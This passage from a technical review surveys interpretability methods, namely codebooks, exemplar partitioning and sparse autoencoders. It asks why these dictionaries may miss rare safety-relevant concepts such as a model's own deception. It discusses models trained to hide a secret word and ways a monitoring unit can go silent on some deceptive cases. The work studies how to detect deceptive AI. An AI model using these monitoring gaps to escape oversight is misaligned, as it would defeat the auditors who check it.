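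A later version of *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) moves dead codes, meaning those unused for about 100 training steps, to the encoder outputs with the largest errors in the batch. This favours a rare feature if it lies far from existing codes, but it can also destroy a good code. With 4,096 activations per step, a perfect code for a one-in-a-million feature would have a 66% chance of going unused long enough to be moved.

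Clustered initialisation starts the codebook from k-means centres, so it has the bias shown in the example. The later version of *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* replaces it with farthest-first selection, which repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. With only three codes, the five points in the example would get a code at any distance above about 8, rather than 25. In a test on news articles with RoBERTa, removing the concepts found this way changed 88% of predictions, compared with 80% after a random start. With Qwen, the random start did better. These tests concern the concepts behind ordinary predictions, so they don't show whether farthest-first selection keeps rare ones.

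Training can also move a code away from the rare feature it started on. To keep more codes in use, Yu and colleagues assign each activation at random to one of its five nearest codes during training, with a weak preference for closer ones. If the nearest code is at a cosine distance of 0.1 and the other four are at 0.3, the nearest is chosen only 23% of the time. A code placed on a rare feature will therefore receive common activations whenever it is among their five nearest, and the running average will pull it towards them.

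### What the codes have revealed

A 2024 experiment applied a VQ-VAE to GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, on a task researchers had already studied in detail. Given "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to", the model should predict "Anna", the indirect object. The experiment used 500 prompts of this type and 500 counterexamples. It recorded the residual stream at 13 depths and replaced each activation of 768 numbers with one code, so each prompt became a sequence of 13 codes.

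A decision tree, which classifies by applying a series of simple tests, then used the codes to tell the two groups apart. It reached 93% accuracy on new prompts with two levels of tests, and 100% with six levels after a change in how it read the codes. But the most informative code appeared to mean only that the next word should be a name.

The second attempt used closer counterexamples, a codebook of 32 codes, and the separate contributions of attention and MLP layers. Accuracy was 89% with five levels. The most important code came from the ninth attention layer, where earlier research had found heads that help the model avoid repeating the wrong name. Replacing activations in that layer confirmed that the layer affected the answer.

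The codes therefore pointed to a real part of the mechanism without anyone labelling them. But half the prompts had the property, so it was far from rare. The experiment also had no comparison with a simple probe, and a plot of the raw final-layer activations already separated the original two groups.

Garg and colleagues applied the idea across layers with CLVQ-VAE, which encodes activations from one layer and reconstructs those of a later layer, for example layer 12 from layer 8 in RoBERTa. They aimed to merge the copies of a feature that the residual stream carries from layer to layer. They tested the method on four language models with movie reviews, news articles, and online comments labelled for toxicity.

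The CLVQ-VAE paper tested whether a code mattered by taking the word that most influenced the model's prediction, removing the direction of its code from the representation of the whole sentence, and running a probe for the correct label. On movie reviews with RoBERTa, the probe's accuracy fell from about 88% to 6%. Guessing between the two labels would give about 50%, so the removal reversed the probe's answers rather than erasing the information about the label. A single-layer version had almost as large an effect in this case. On toxic comments, CLVQ-VAE lowered RoBERTa's probe accuracy by 33% in relative terms, compared with 1% for the single-layer version and 38% for ordinary clustering. The effects on Llama-2-7B were small, between 2% and 13%.

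People found the codes fairly readable. Fourteen annotators guessed the model's verdict on a review from only a cloud of the words that shared a code. They were right 78% of the time, compared with 54% for clustering, although the study covered only 19 reviews.

CLVQ-VAE's decoder receives both the codes and the encoder's unquantised outputs, a weakness that matters more for safety than for these tests. Garg and colleagues argue that this lets the codes mainly represent high-level concepts while the unquantised outputs carry low-level detail, but nothing restricts those outputs to low-level detail. A rare feature could improve the reconstruction through them without affecting which code is chosen, so a low reconstruction error is not evidence that the codes are complete.

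*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* uses a similar design within one layer, also with 400 codes, partly to save memory. Hierarchical clustering, an older way of grouping activations, used about 300 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 tokens and exceeded 512 gigabytes before reaching 300,000. The codebook needed about 50 gigabytes for 300,000 tokens.

Yu and colleagues also learn their codes instead of using k-means because k-means often yields clusters "dominated" by frequency. In one example, RoBERTa correctly labels an article about Olympic swimmers as sports news. The k-means cluster meant to explain this label consists mainly of punctuation and function words, while the learned code groups words such as "freestyle" and "Thorpe". Language model judges preferred the learned codes to k-means in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. But removing the k-means directions reduced probe accuracy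 more than removing the learned ones in 7 of the 12.

The only evidence that frequency is the cause is two example clusters and the hypothesis that function words fill dense regions of activation space, which is thin support. Yu and colleagues kept at most 20 occurrences of each word before fitting, so commas were no more frequent in the data than common nouns. Raw word counts therefore can't explain the clusters, though the density of similar activations still may. The first version of the method also started its codebook from k-means centres, so its more readable codes aren't evidence that it covers outlying activations better. The researchers also discarded words that occurred fewer than five times, so the data for every method lacked some rare activations.

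### Opening a new code by distance

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) builds a codebook without a training objective. The method reads activations in a stream, subtracts a fixed centre and compares their directions. If an activation lies within a set distance of an existing code, it joins the nearest one. Otherwise it becomes a new code, called an exemplar, which stays fixed. The method thus limits the largest error instead of the average one.

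In the k-means example, a threshold of 5 standard deviations would give the small cluster its own code at any distance above 5, whether the cluster had one point, five or 5,000.

The researcher sets the threshold as a percentile of the distances between pairs of sampled activations, and the size of the codebook follows from it. On one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, the results were:

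| Percentile | Codes | Tokens read | Concept detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 226 | 294,912 | 0.889 |
| 4 | 686 | 573,440 | 0.919 |
| 2 | 2,037 | 1,589,248 | 0.915 |
| 1 | 5,796 | 3,620,864 | 0.937 |
| 0.5 | 18,674 | 11,943,936 | 0.930 |

Each halving of the percentile roughly triples the number of codes. The score measures how well the best single code for each of 500 named concepts separates texts with the concept from texts without it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best SAE under the same selection rule scored 0.911 and was trained on about a thousand times as many tokens. Tripling the codebook from 5,796 to 18,674 codes did not improve the score.

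Frequency still matters in one respect, because the feature has to appear in the stream at least once. Construction stops after a batch of 16,384 activations produces no new code. For the coarsest codebook in the table, it stopped so early that a one-in-a-million feature had only a 26% chance of appearing in the data. For the codebook at the 1st percentile, the chance was 97%. A longer stream is an easy remedy because the method needs no training, although Rumbelow did not test longer stopping windows.

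A harder problem is that an isolated activation gets its own code whether it reflects deception or a garbled web page. The codes also depend on the order in which activations arrive, because the first one in a region becomes its exemplar.

Rumbelow proposes setting aside the regions most likely to change with the order, using a score that needs only one codebook:

$$D_i = \log_{10}\!\left(n_i\, c_i^2\right),$$

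where $n_i$ is the number of activations in region $i$ and $c_i$ measures how closely their directions agree, with 1 for perfect agreement. To test the score, Rumbelow rebuilt codebooks with the data in five different orders and matched their regions by average direction. The highest-scoring fifth of regions had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to 0.83 with their counterparts, and the lowest-scoring fifth 0.59 to 0.62.

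Filtering by this score brings back the bias against rare features. Five activations in perfect agreement score 0.7, while 5,000 loosely related ones with $c_i = 0.5$ score 3.1, so an auditor filtering by the score would discard the small, tight cluster first.

One experiment shows what such a filter could miss. It used 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give clues about a secret word without saying it. Rumbelow recorded activations at two fixed formatting tokens before each reply and looked for regions that the trained model's activations entered but the original model's did not. In 17 of the 21 models, at least one such region had the secret word among the four vocabulary entries closest to its average direction. In two more, the closest entries were related words. The region for "cloud" held only five activations, while many others held about 300. Checking only the two regions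 with the largest excess of activations from the trained model found 13 of the words and missed "cloud".

Rumbelow used the secret word to pick the best region for each model, which an auditor could not do. The secret was also relevant to every transcript, so it was hidden but not rare. Harmful requests were not rare in another test either, where they made up half of the prompts. At the best layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, at least 99% of harmful prompts fell into regions with no harmless ones. These included most of the harmful requests that the models answered, so the codes could flag a request as harmful even when the model's reply gave no warning.

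Grouping activations by distance does not help isolate a feature that is always weak. Two activations count as close when their strongest features agree, so a region tends to reflect those features. Rumbelow showed this with 300 short prompts that each named a background colour in brackets and then a main colour. A coarse codebook had three regions, one for each main colour. A finer one separated all six colour pairs, but no region represented a background colour by itself.

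If deception were a weaker feature than topic, a fine enough codebook would likewise have one region for deception about finance, another for deception about medicine, and so on for every topic. Each region would be rarer than deception as a whole, and its label would probably name the topic. A code that describes an activation as a sum of parts, such as a sparse autoencoder's, can use the same unit for deception across all topics.

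## Sparse autoencoders: how sparse a description should be

Researchers choose how many units a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has in its dictionary and how many may be active at once. These choices strongly affect whether the trained SAE uses the same unit for deception across all topics. Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting the number of active units against the reconstruction error, and they prefer the one that is lower on both. But an SAE can do well on this plot by blending concepts, or by leaving a concept's unit off in some cases where the concept is present.

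### Encoder, decoder and loss

For an activation $h$, an SAE computes

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ acts as one unit's detector, and the corresponding column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the dictionary vector that the unit adds to the reconstruction. The biases $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are constant offsets, and the function $\sigma$ sets most entries of the code $z$ to zero. A unit's detector can differ from its dictionary vector, so the unit can add a concept to the reconstruction without reliably detecting it.

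Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(z) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, $S$ is a penalty on active units, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is an optional term that revives units that have stopped activating. Early SAEs used ReLU for $\sigma$ and an L1 penalty, which penalises the total strength of the active units. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ strongest units for each activation and needs no penalty. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so one token can have more active units than another. JumpReLU gives each unit a threshold and keeps only values above it.

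### Counting the bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way of sending activations to a friend. The friend receives the decoder once, at a cost that becomes negligible over enough data, and then a code for each token. For every active unit, the sender transmits an index number and a strength, so the description length per token is at most

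$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 m),$$

where $L_0$ is the average number of active units, $B$ is the number of bits per strength and $m$ is the width of the dictionary.

Their example is an SAE for GPT-2 small with 25,000 units, of which 65 are active on average. Each active unit takes 7 bits for its strength and 14.6 bits to identify it, so a token takes $65 \times (7 + 14.6)$, or 1,405 bits. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits.

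They also consider an extremely sparse code, in which the dictionary has one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens and exactly one entry is active. They give its length as 13,993 bits, which comes from multiplying the 7 bits for the strength by the 1,999 bits for the index. Their formula adds the two, which gives about 2,006 bits. The extreme code is therefore much shorter than the raw activation and not much longer than the SAE's. The main problem is that the dictionary would need about $10^{602}$ entries, so the number of bits needed to send the decoder would never become negligible.

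The comparison with raw activations also unfairly favors the SAE, as Ayonrinde and colleagues partly acknowledge, because the SAE recovers only 93% of the variance. If the raw activation is allowed the same 7% error, an ideal code needs at most 1,473 bits, by the Gaussian rate–distortion formula. The SAE's description shrinks to about 1,100 bits if the sender transmits the set of active units without an order. So the SAE may have little or no advantage as pure compression.

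The advantage of a sparse autoencoder's code is that people can read its parts separately. Ayonrinde and colleagues call this requirement independent additivity, meaning that the explanation of several active units together should be the sum of their separate explanations. An efficient code without this property could be as hard to read as the activation itself.

### Strokes, dots and whole digits

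Under the minimum description length principle, the best description is the shortest one that meets a chosen error limit. To apply it, Ayonrinde and colleagues train SAEs with different widths and sparsities to about the same error, round the feature strengths as coarsely as that error allows, and pick the SAE whose codes take the fewest bits.

They tried this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Narrow SAEs with many active units learned small fragments and dots, and most of their description length encoded how strongly the units were active. Very wide SAEs with few active units learned near-copies of whole digits, and most of their description length encoded which units were active. The shortest description lay in between, where the units looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This fits the intuition that good parts are reusable. However, they judged the strokes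 to be more meaningful by looking at a sample of units, and language model activations have no equally obvious parts.

Because the limit applies to the average error, the principle also favours an SAE that leaves out a one-in-a-million feature, unless the average error is already at the limit.

### When splitting a feature saves bits

A wider SAE often divides a feature into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Some splits are useful, but splitting can also produce dozens of units for the letter "P" in different contexts, as earlier researchers found. Ayonrinde and colleagues derived a rule for when a split is worthwhile.

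Suppose features $A$ and $B$ are each on or off. An SAE can have one unit for each, with both active when both features are present. Or it can have three units that are never active together: one for $A$ alone, one for $B$ alone, and one that writes the sum of the two. The reconstructions are identical. With $H(p)$ for the entropy of an event with probability $p$, the description lengths are

$$H(p_A) + H(p_B) \quad\text{and}\quad H(p_A - p_{AB}) + H(p_B - p_{AB}) + H(p_{AB}),$$

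where $p_{AB}$ is the probability that both are present. Splitting always lowers the average number of active units, by $p_{AB}$, so a sparsity penalty always favours it. It lowers the description length only if the features occur together often enough. If each is present on 10% of tokens, they would coincide on 1% by chance, and splitting starts to save bits when they coincide on about 2.5%.

The rule assumes that the sender describes each unit separately. A code that used the relationships between units would need the same number of bits for both dictionaries, because both convey the same facts.

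### What one concept per unit costs

The description-length view counts bits without asking whether each unit means one thing. In the toy model from which they derived the cost of omitted concepts, Mencattini and colleagues add polysemanticity as a third quantity beside rate and distortion. They measure it by comparing each of the $m$ dictionary vectors $\hat{v}_i$ with the true concept directions $v_\ell$:

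$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1 - \max_{\ell}\,\cos^2(\hat{v}_i, v_\ell)\Big).$$

A vector that points along one concept adds nothing to the sum, while an equal blend of two concepts at right angles adds one half.

Mencattini and colleagues' strongest results assume that each concept is either on or off, and that concept vectors have length one and are at right angles to one another. They also assume that the SAE has no biases and that each dictionary vector is either a single concept or an unweighted sum of concepts. When every unit stands for one concept, they further assume that the encoder and decoder use the same vectors, which they show has no downside in this setting.

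Under these assumptions, a one-concept-per-unit dictionary that reports only concepts that are present obeys a simple identity:

$$D + R = \mathbb{E}[\text{number of concepts present}].$$

Here $D$ is the average squared error and $R$ is the average number of active units. The identity holds because every concept that is present either has an active unit, which adds 1 to the count, or has none, which adds 1 to the squared error.

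Merging two concepts into one unit can give a lower total of rate and error than using separate units. When both concepts occur together, one active unit that writes both removes two units of error for one unit of rate. If the pair is common enough, the best dictionary with limited slots or limited active units contains merged units. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that polysemantic units can be the correct solution to the problem the SAE was given, not a failure of training.

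The qualitative trade-off doesn't depend on any of these assumptions. For any fixed family of SAEs, a stricter limit on polysemanticity can't lower the best achievable rate or error, because it only removes options. Mencattini and colleagues also found the trade-off in SAEs they trained on 20 synthetic concepts represented in six dimensions, too few for all the concepts to lie at right angles.

They infer that reducing polysemanticity without increasing the rate or error requires different training data. That is right within a fixed family of SAEs, but an auditor may accept a somewhat longer description to get units that each have one meaning.

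### Three concepts and two slots

A small example shows what happens to a rare dangerous concept. Suppose 10% of tokens involve honest role-play, 0.1% role-play with deception, 5% an unrelated topic, and the rest none of these. The SAE has two units, and both may be active at once.

| The two units stand for | Average squared error | Error if mistakes about deception count $w$ times |
|---|---|---|
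| Role-play; topic | 0.001 | $0.001w$ |
| Role-play; deception | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Role-play alone; role-play plus deception | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Role-play plus deception; topic | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Deception; topic | 0.101 | 0.101 |

The best dictionary omits deception, which gives it an error of 0.001. The identity holds, since the expected number of concepts present (0.152) equals the average number of active units (0.151) plus the error (0.001). The best dictionary would include deception only if errors on it counted more than 50 times as much as other errors.

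The threshold of 50 depends on how common the competing topic is. If the unrelated topic occurred on 0.5% of tokens instead of 5%, a weight of 5 would be enough. In an SAE with tens of thousands of units, deception only has to displace the least valuable feature that already has a unit, so a concept present on one token in a thousand would often be common enough. A much rarer concept would still need a large weight, as in the example.

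Making deception more common in the training data also adds it to the dictionary, but not always as a separate code. Suppose the SAE is fitted to transcripts in which 6% of tokens involve deceptive role-play, 4% honest role-play and 5% the unrelated topic. Units for role-play and the topic leave an error of 0.06. Replacing the role-play unit with one that merges role-play and deception lowers the error to 0.04, the lowest of any pair in the table. The dictionary then has a code that includes deception but none for role-play alone, and researchers could not use that code to learn what deception looks like outside role-play.

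### Absorption

With a third slot, the SAE in the original example can represent all three concepts perfectly, but a sparsity penalty still affects how it does so. If role-play, deception and the topic each have a separate unit, an average of 0.152 units are active. The SAE can reduce this to 0.151, with equally good reconstruction, by turning the role-play unit off during deceptive role-play and using the deception unit to represent both concepts. A person monitoring the role-play unit would then see no activity on the deceptive role-play tokens, which matter most.

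Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found this failure in real SAEs and named it feature absorption. It arises when one concept implies another, as "the word is *short*" implies "the word starts with S". The unit for the general concept fails to activate on some specific cases, and the units for those cases also represent the general concept.

One clear example comes from an SAE with about 16,000 units, trained on an early layer of Gemma-2-2B. One unit is active on most words that start with S, but not on "short", although the model can spell the word and a probe detects its first letter. A different unit, which tracks variants of "short", is active on that word instead. Its dictionary vector has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main unit's. But it is about five times as strong when active, so it contributes a similar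 amount of "starts with S".

Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model used this contribution by removing the "short" unit and measuring how strongly the model still favoured the correct first letter. Removing it had a far larger effect than removing any other unit. When they first took the "starts with S" direction out of the unit's vector, removing the rest of the unit had no significant effect, which showed that the "short" unit had taken over the information about spelling.

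They found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly released ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably undercounts absorption because it leaves out cases where several units share the absorbed concept or where the main unit is still weakly active. It also relies on removing units from the word itself, so it stops working after layer 17, where the model has already moved the spelling information to a later token.

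Spelling was a convenient test because every answer is known, but it doesn't show how often absorption affects deception. Chanin and colleagues point out that the pattern would be dangerous for monitoring. A deception unit might be active on nearly every example of deception that a researcher examines and still be off for, say, fake invoices, because a unit for invoices has absorbed the concept. The researcher would never find this gap by examining the texts on which the deception unit is most active.

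Minimizing description length doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the sender describes each unit separately, the role-play and deception units in the example take 0.4836 bits per token when they overlap and 0.4804 with absorption, when the role-play unit stays off during deception. Absorption gives the shorter description for any general concept that is present less than half the time.

Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a hierarchical code as an alternative. The sender first transmits whether the general concept is present and, only if it is, whether the specific one is too. This takes 0.4803 bits in the example and lets both units be active together. The saving over absorption is tiny because deception is so rare, so the pressure to keep the role-play unit reliable would have to come from the SAE's structure rather than the bits saved.

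### Hedging

A concept without its own unit can alter the units for other concepts. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied this in an SAE with one unit and two features at right angles. When the features were independent, the unit learned the more common one correctly. When the second feature was more likely to appear with the first, the unit's vector also included some of the second. When the second was less likely to appear with the first, the vector included a negative amount of it.

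The reconstruction error explains these signs. Suppose the unit is active exactly when feature 1 is present. The amount of feature 2 that it should write to minimise the error is

$$P(f_2 \mid f_1) - P(f_2 \mid \text{not } f_1),$$

and the decoder bias supplies the amount expected when feature 1 is absent. A blurred guess about feature 2 has a lower average error than no guess.

In the two-slot example, deception is present on about 1% of role-play tokens. The role-play unit therefore adds 1% of the deception vector whenever role-play is present, honest or not, which reduces the error from omitting deception from 0.001 to 0.00099. A probe might detect this small component in the unit's dictionary vector, but the unit would be hardly more active on deceptive tokens than on honest ones.

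The formula also explains an apparent disagreement. Chanin and colleagues attribute hedging to correlation between features. Mencattini and colleagues reply that it depends on how often concepts occur together, and give a case in which units merge without any correlation. But their model has no decoder bias, so the second term in the formula disappears and any co-occurrence favours some mixing. Most real SAEs have a bias, and mixing independent features then has no benefit, at least in this simple case.

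To look for hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues trained one, added 64 new units, and continued training both the original and the extended version. If the old units had been hedging, they should lose some of the directions that the new units take over. One new unit tracked style sheets in web pages, and the old unit that lost the most of that direction tracked an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets. Across SAEs with 128 to 65,536 units, hedging fell sharply as width increased but never reached zero.

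This leaves researchers with an awkward choice, because a wider dictionary reduces hedging and increases absorption.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure to have fewer active units | Pressure to reduce squared error |
| The affected concept | Has its own unit, which is sometimes off | Has no unit, and leaks into others |
| Relationship needed | One concept implies the other | The concepts are correlated |
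| Effect of a wider dictionary | Worse | Better |

A Matryoshka SAE is designed to prevent absorption by nesting several dictionaries, such as the first 128 units, the first 512 and so on, and requiring each to reconstruct the activation on its own. The general units have to stay reliable because the smallest dictionary has no specific units to take their place. But a dictionary of 128 units is very narrow, so it hedges more. Chanin and colleagues reduced the weight on the smaller dictionaries, multiplying it by 0.75 at each step down, and got better results on several measures than a standard SAE or an ordinary Matryoshka SAE. They don't expect one setting to balance absorption and hedging for every concept.

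### Too few active units

An SAE can mix features even when its dictionary has enough slots for all of them. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) created synthetic activations from five features, with an average of two present at a time. An SAE with an average of two active units ($L_0 = 2$) recovered all five. They then started another SAE at the correct solution but limited its $L_0$ to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, mixing some of one feature into the units for the other four features, which were correlated with it.

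A larger test used 50 correlated features, with 11 present on average. At an $L_0$ of 5, every unit in the trained SAE was a mixture of features. Yet its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features under the same limit, so a plot of sparsity against error would make the trained SAE look better than the correct dictionary.

An $L_0$ of 18 also produced mixed units, but many other units stayed correct. SAEs that began training with too many active units and moved gradually to 11 still learned the true features, while those that began with too few never fully recovered.

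The true features of real activations are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect signs of the correct $L_0$. If many units contain pieces of the same concepts, their dictionary vectors should overlap more. In the synthetic data, the average overlap was lowest at the correct $L_0$. They then trained SAEs with 32,768 units on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and tested each on more than 100 tasks in which a few units have to detect a labelled concept. The overlap rose sharply below an $L_0$ of about 200, and detection was best near that value.

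Many publicly released SAEs, including some for large models, have an $L_0$ below 100. If this result holds more widely, most SAEs in use are too sparse. A "deception" unit could then also include components of role-play, fiction and politeness, and negative components of features that rarely occur with deception. Adding that unit's vector to a model's activations to steer its behaviour would add these other components too.

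There may be no single correct $L_0$, though. On one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the overlap stayed low over a broad range, so it was more useful for ruling out a bad $L_0$ than for finding the best one. At an $L_0$ of 750, some units seemed cleaner than at 200, while others seemed active too often. A limit shared by all units can be too strict for one concept and too loose for another. This may be why JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each unit, performed better at high $L_0$.

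The shortest description doesn't identify the right $L_0$ either. Ayonrinde and colleagues' formula gives an SAE of width 32,768 a description length of 2,200 bits per token at an $L_0$ of 100 and 4,400 at 200. The longer description may be worth having because its reconstruction is better, but the minimum description length principle applies only to comparisons between SAEs with nearly equal error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that it therefore can't be used to choose an $L_0$ for a dictionary of fixed width.

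### An audit of quality scores

Sparsity and error can't show whether units are clean, so researchers also use separate quality scores. Mencattini and colleagues tested nine of these on published SAEs for Gemma. In their theory, a stricter limit on rate or error can't lower the minimum polysemanticity an SAE can reach. So they collected pairs in which one SAE had no more active units and no more error than the other, and was strictly better on at least one of the two. They expected that SAE to be the more polysemantic, and counted how often each score ordered the pair the opposite way. A random score would do so half the time.

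| Score | Pairs in the wrong order, TopK SAEs | Pairs in the wrong order, ReLU SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic interpretation | 89% | 99% |
| Absorption | 48% | 77% |
| Splitting | 44% | 41% |
| Detection with a few units | 35% | 71% |

None of the nine scores agreed strongly with the expected order. Automatic interpretation, in which a language model judges how well the units can be explained, did worst despite being the most expensive.

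That is a reason to be cautious about automatic interpretation scores, but the test is weaker than it looks from the numbers. The theorem concerns the least polysemantic SAE possible under given limits, and a trained SAE can be far from that optimum. A poorly trained SAE may have more active units, more error and more mixing than a well-trained one. A perfectly accurate score would then fail the test for showing the extra mixing.

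The theorem also holds only within a fixed family of SAEs. At a given width, more active units normally mean less error, so when one SAE has both fewer active units and less error than another, the two probably often differ in width or training. A wider dictionary can be better on all three measures at once. Mencattini and colleagues describe the audit as evidence that current scores are misaligned with the theory, not as a definitive measurement of interpretability. Even a score that passed the audit would satisfy only a necessary condition. Because these scores summarise a whole SAE, an SAE with a good score could still contain a faulty deception unit.

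### Dictionaries made of blocks

All of these SAEs give each unit a single direction. A feature that varies along a curve or surface therefore needs many units, and the SAE has to transmit the index of each active one. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) instead groups dictionary vectors into blocks. Its encoder keeps the $k$ blocks with the greatest total strength and sets the rest to zero, but any number of vectors within a kept block can be active. A block's total strength measures how strongly a concept is present, and the strengths of its individual vectors show where the activation lies within the concept's range of variation.

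Grouping dictionary vectors into blocks reduces the number of bits needed to record which vectors are active. With $G$ blocks of $b$ vectors each, identifying $k$ active blocks takes $\log_2\binom{G}{k}$ bits, while identifying the same number of vectors separately takes $\log_2\binom{Gb}{kb}$. For 16 active blocks out of 8,192, with three vectors in each, this takes about 164 bits instead of 497. The full description length also includes the strengths of the active vectors, the remaining error and a share of the bits needed to send the dictionary, so larger blocks are not always better.

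Fel and colleagues tested three versions on DINOv3, a vision model. In the version whose vectors are at right angles within each block, blocks needed fewer bits than single directions to reach the same error, at every width and sparsity they tried. The best block size was usually between two and four. In a version with fewer constraints on its vectors, single directions were sometimes about as good. Blocks allowed up to 16 dimensions effectively used about three on average.

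The blocks also kept concepts together. In synthetic data made from known curves and surfaces, a single block recovered 93% to 97% of the variance in a feature's contribution, while a standard SAE spread it over several units and recovered about 53%. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, one block covered curves of every orientation. Researchers had previously found these curves divided among many neurons and SAE units.

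If a common feature that varies continuously needs only one block, more of the dictionary is left for rarer features, which would ease the problem that Michaud and colleagues identified. But a simple on/off feature would also occupy a whole block, and would take up more of the dictionary as the block size grows.

Fel and colleagues did not test rare features. They allowed an error of 20% of the variance because image classification and segmentation still worked at that level, but a code can stay within that limit while omitting nearly everything rare. They also suspect that blocks would not suit language if applied directly, since its structure may be hierarchical or unfold over time in ways that a fixed group of directions does not capture.

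## Rare and safety-relevant concepts that sparse autoencoders miss

An SAE that minimises average error should use its limited units for the most frequent features. Experiments on language models largely support this prediction, but they show that the choice of training text and chance also affect which features the SAE learns. An auditor who searches a dictionary for a deception unit and finds none therefore has to consider how likely the SAE was to learn one.

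### How common a concept has to be

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. The widest had about 34 million units. All three had fewer than 300 units active on an average token and explained at least 65% of the variance.

To check whether a concept had its own unit, the researchers gave the model a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five units most active on the last token. Claude described what each unit responded to, and a person judged whether the description was specifically about the concept. They tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name occurred in text like the SAEs' training data.

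Common names almost always had a unit, and very rare ones almost never did. In each SAE, a concept had a 50% chance of having a unit when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live units (those active at least once in a sample of ten million tokens).

| Width | Dead units | Live units | Even chance of a unit at slightly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
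| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

Making the dictionary 32 times as wide lowered the threshold by a factor of only about 11, because many of the extra units were dead. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live units. For activations of 4,096 numbers, the encoder and decoder of such an SAE would have about 8 trillion parameters. If each unit needs a fixed number of examples to learn its concept, the training data would have to grow in proportion too.

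The test for dead units may wrongly count units for some rare concepts as dead. If a unit perfectly detected a concept that occurs once in 12 million tokens, and was active on one token per mention, it would have an over 40% chance of staying inactive throughout the ten-million-token sample. In practice, many units are active on several tokens per mention, which makes this mistake less likely.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found units for only about 60% of them, even in the widest SAE. They add that the reconstruction may still contain information about a concept that has no unit of its own. For example, a unit for "large non-capital city" and one for "in New York state" would together identify New York City without a unit for the city itself.

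Occurrences of deception are harder to count than place names. Stories and news reports about lying are common on the web, but examples of a model misleading its own user may hardly appear there. The SAEs contained units for deception and power-seeking, but Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies is different from telling them. A dictionary could have a unit for knowledge about lying but none for the model's own lying.

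Rare features are also slower to learn. According to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), the average update to a feature's dictionary vector is proportional to the probability that the feature is active, so the same error produces a smaller correction for a rarer feature. The paper proposes a training method that cancels this factor, and the method improved the learning of rare features in a test on synthetic data. The data had 16,384 features and the SAE had as many units, so a shortage of units can't explain a missing feature. However, synthetic features are much simpler than a language model's.

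In vision models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) likewise finds that a concept's frequency affects how well a unit matches it. The paper also shows that a large dictionary can look more complete than it is. Matching scores rose with dictionary size even for an untrained SAE, because more units give more chances of an accidental match. With the untrained SAE's scores subtracted as a baseline, one type of SAE scored best with only 512 units.

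### Refusal in web text and in conversations

Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether an SAE can capture a concept only if it is common in the SAE's training data or only if it is common in the model's, because the two datasets were very similar. A 2024 experiment on refusal varied only the SAE's training data. The researchers trained two SAEs on the same middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Each SAE had 32,768 units and trained on 400 million tokens. One used web text from the Pile, a public dataset, wrapped in the model's chat format. The other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots.

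The researchers tested whether a few units could reproduce the model's refusal direction. They computed this direction from activations just before the reply, subtracting the average on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones.

| | Web-text SAE | Chat SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, web text | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Variance explained, conversations | 75.4% | 81.2% |
| Average active units, conversations | 75 | 57 |
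| Units needed to beat the chat SAE's best single unit at reproducing refusal | more than 32 | – |

The web-text SAE represented refusal badly, even though it explained only about six percentage points less of the variance in conversations than the chat SAE. Its most relevant unit was often active at the end of the assistant's replies, and the next most relevant was active on line breaks, often in texts about chemistry. The chat SAE's top two units were active at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refused.

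The researchers then removed single directions from the model's activations while it responded to 100 harmful requests. Removing the chat SAE's best unit suppressed refusals slightly more than removing the refusal direction, and more than removing the web-text unit closest to that direction. The web-text unit seemed to track mentions of harm in general and was active on words such as "bomb".

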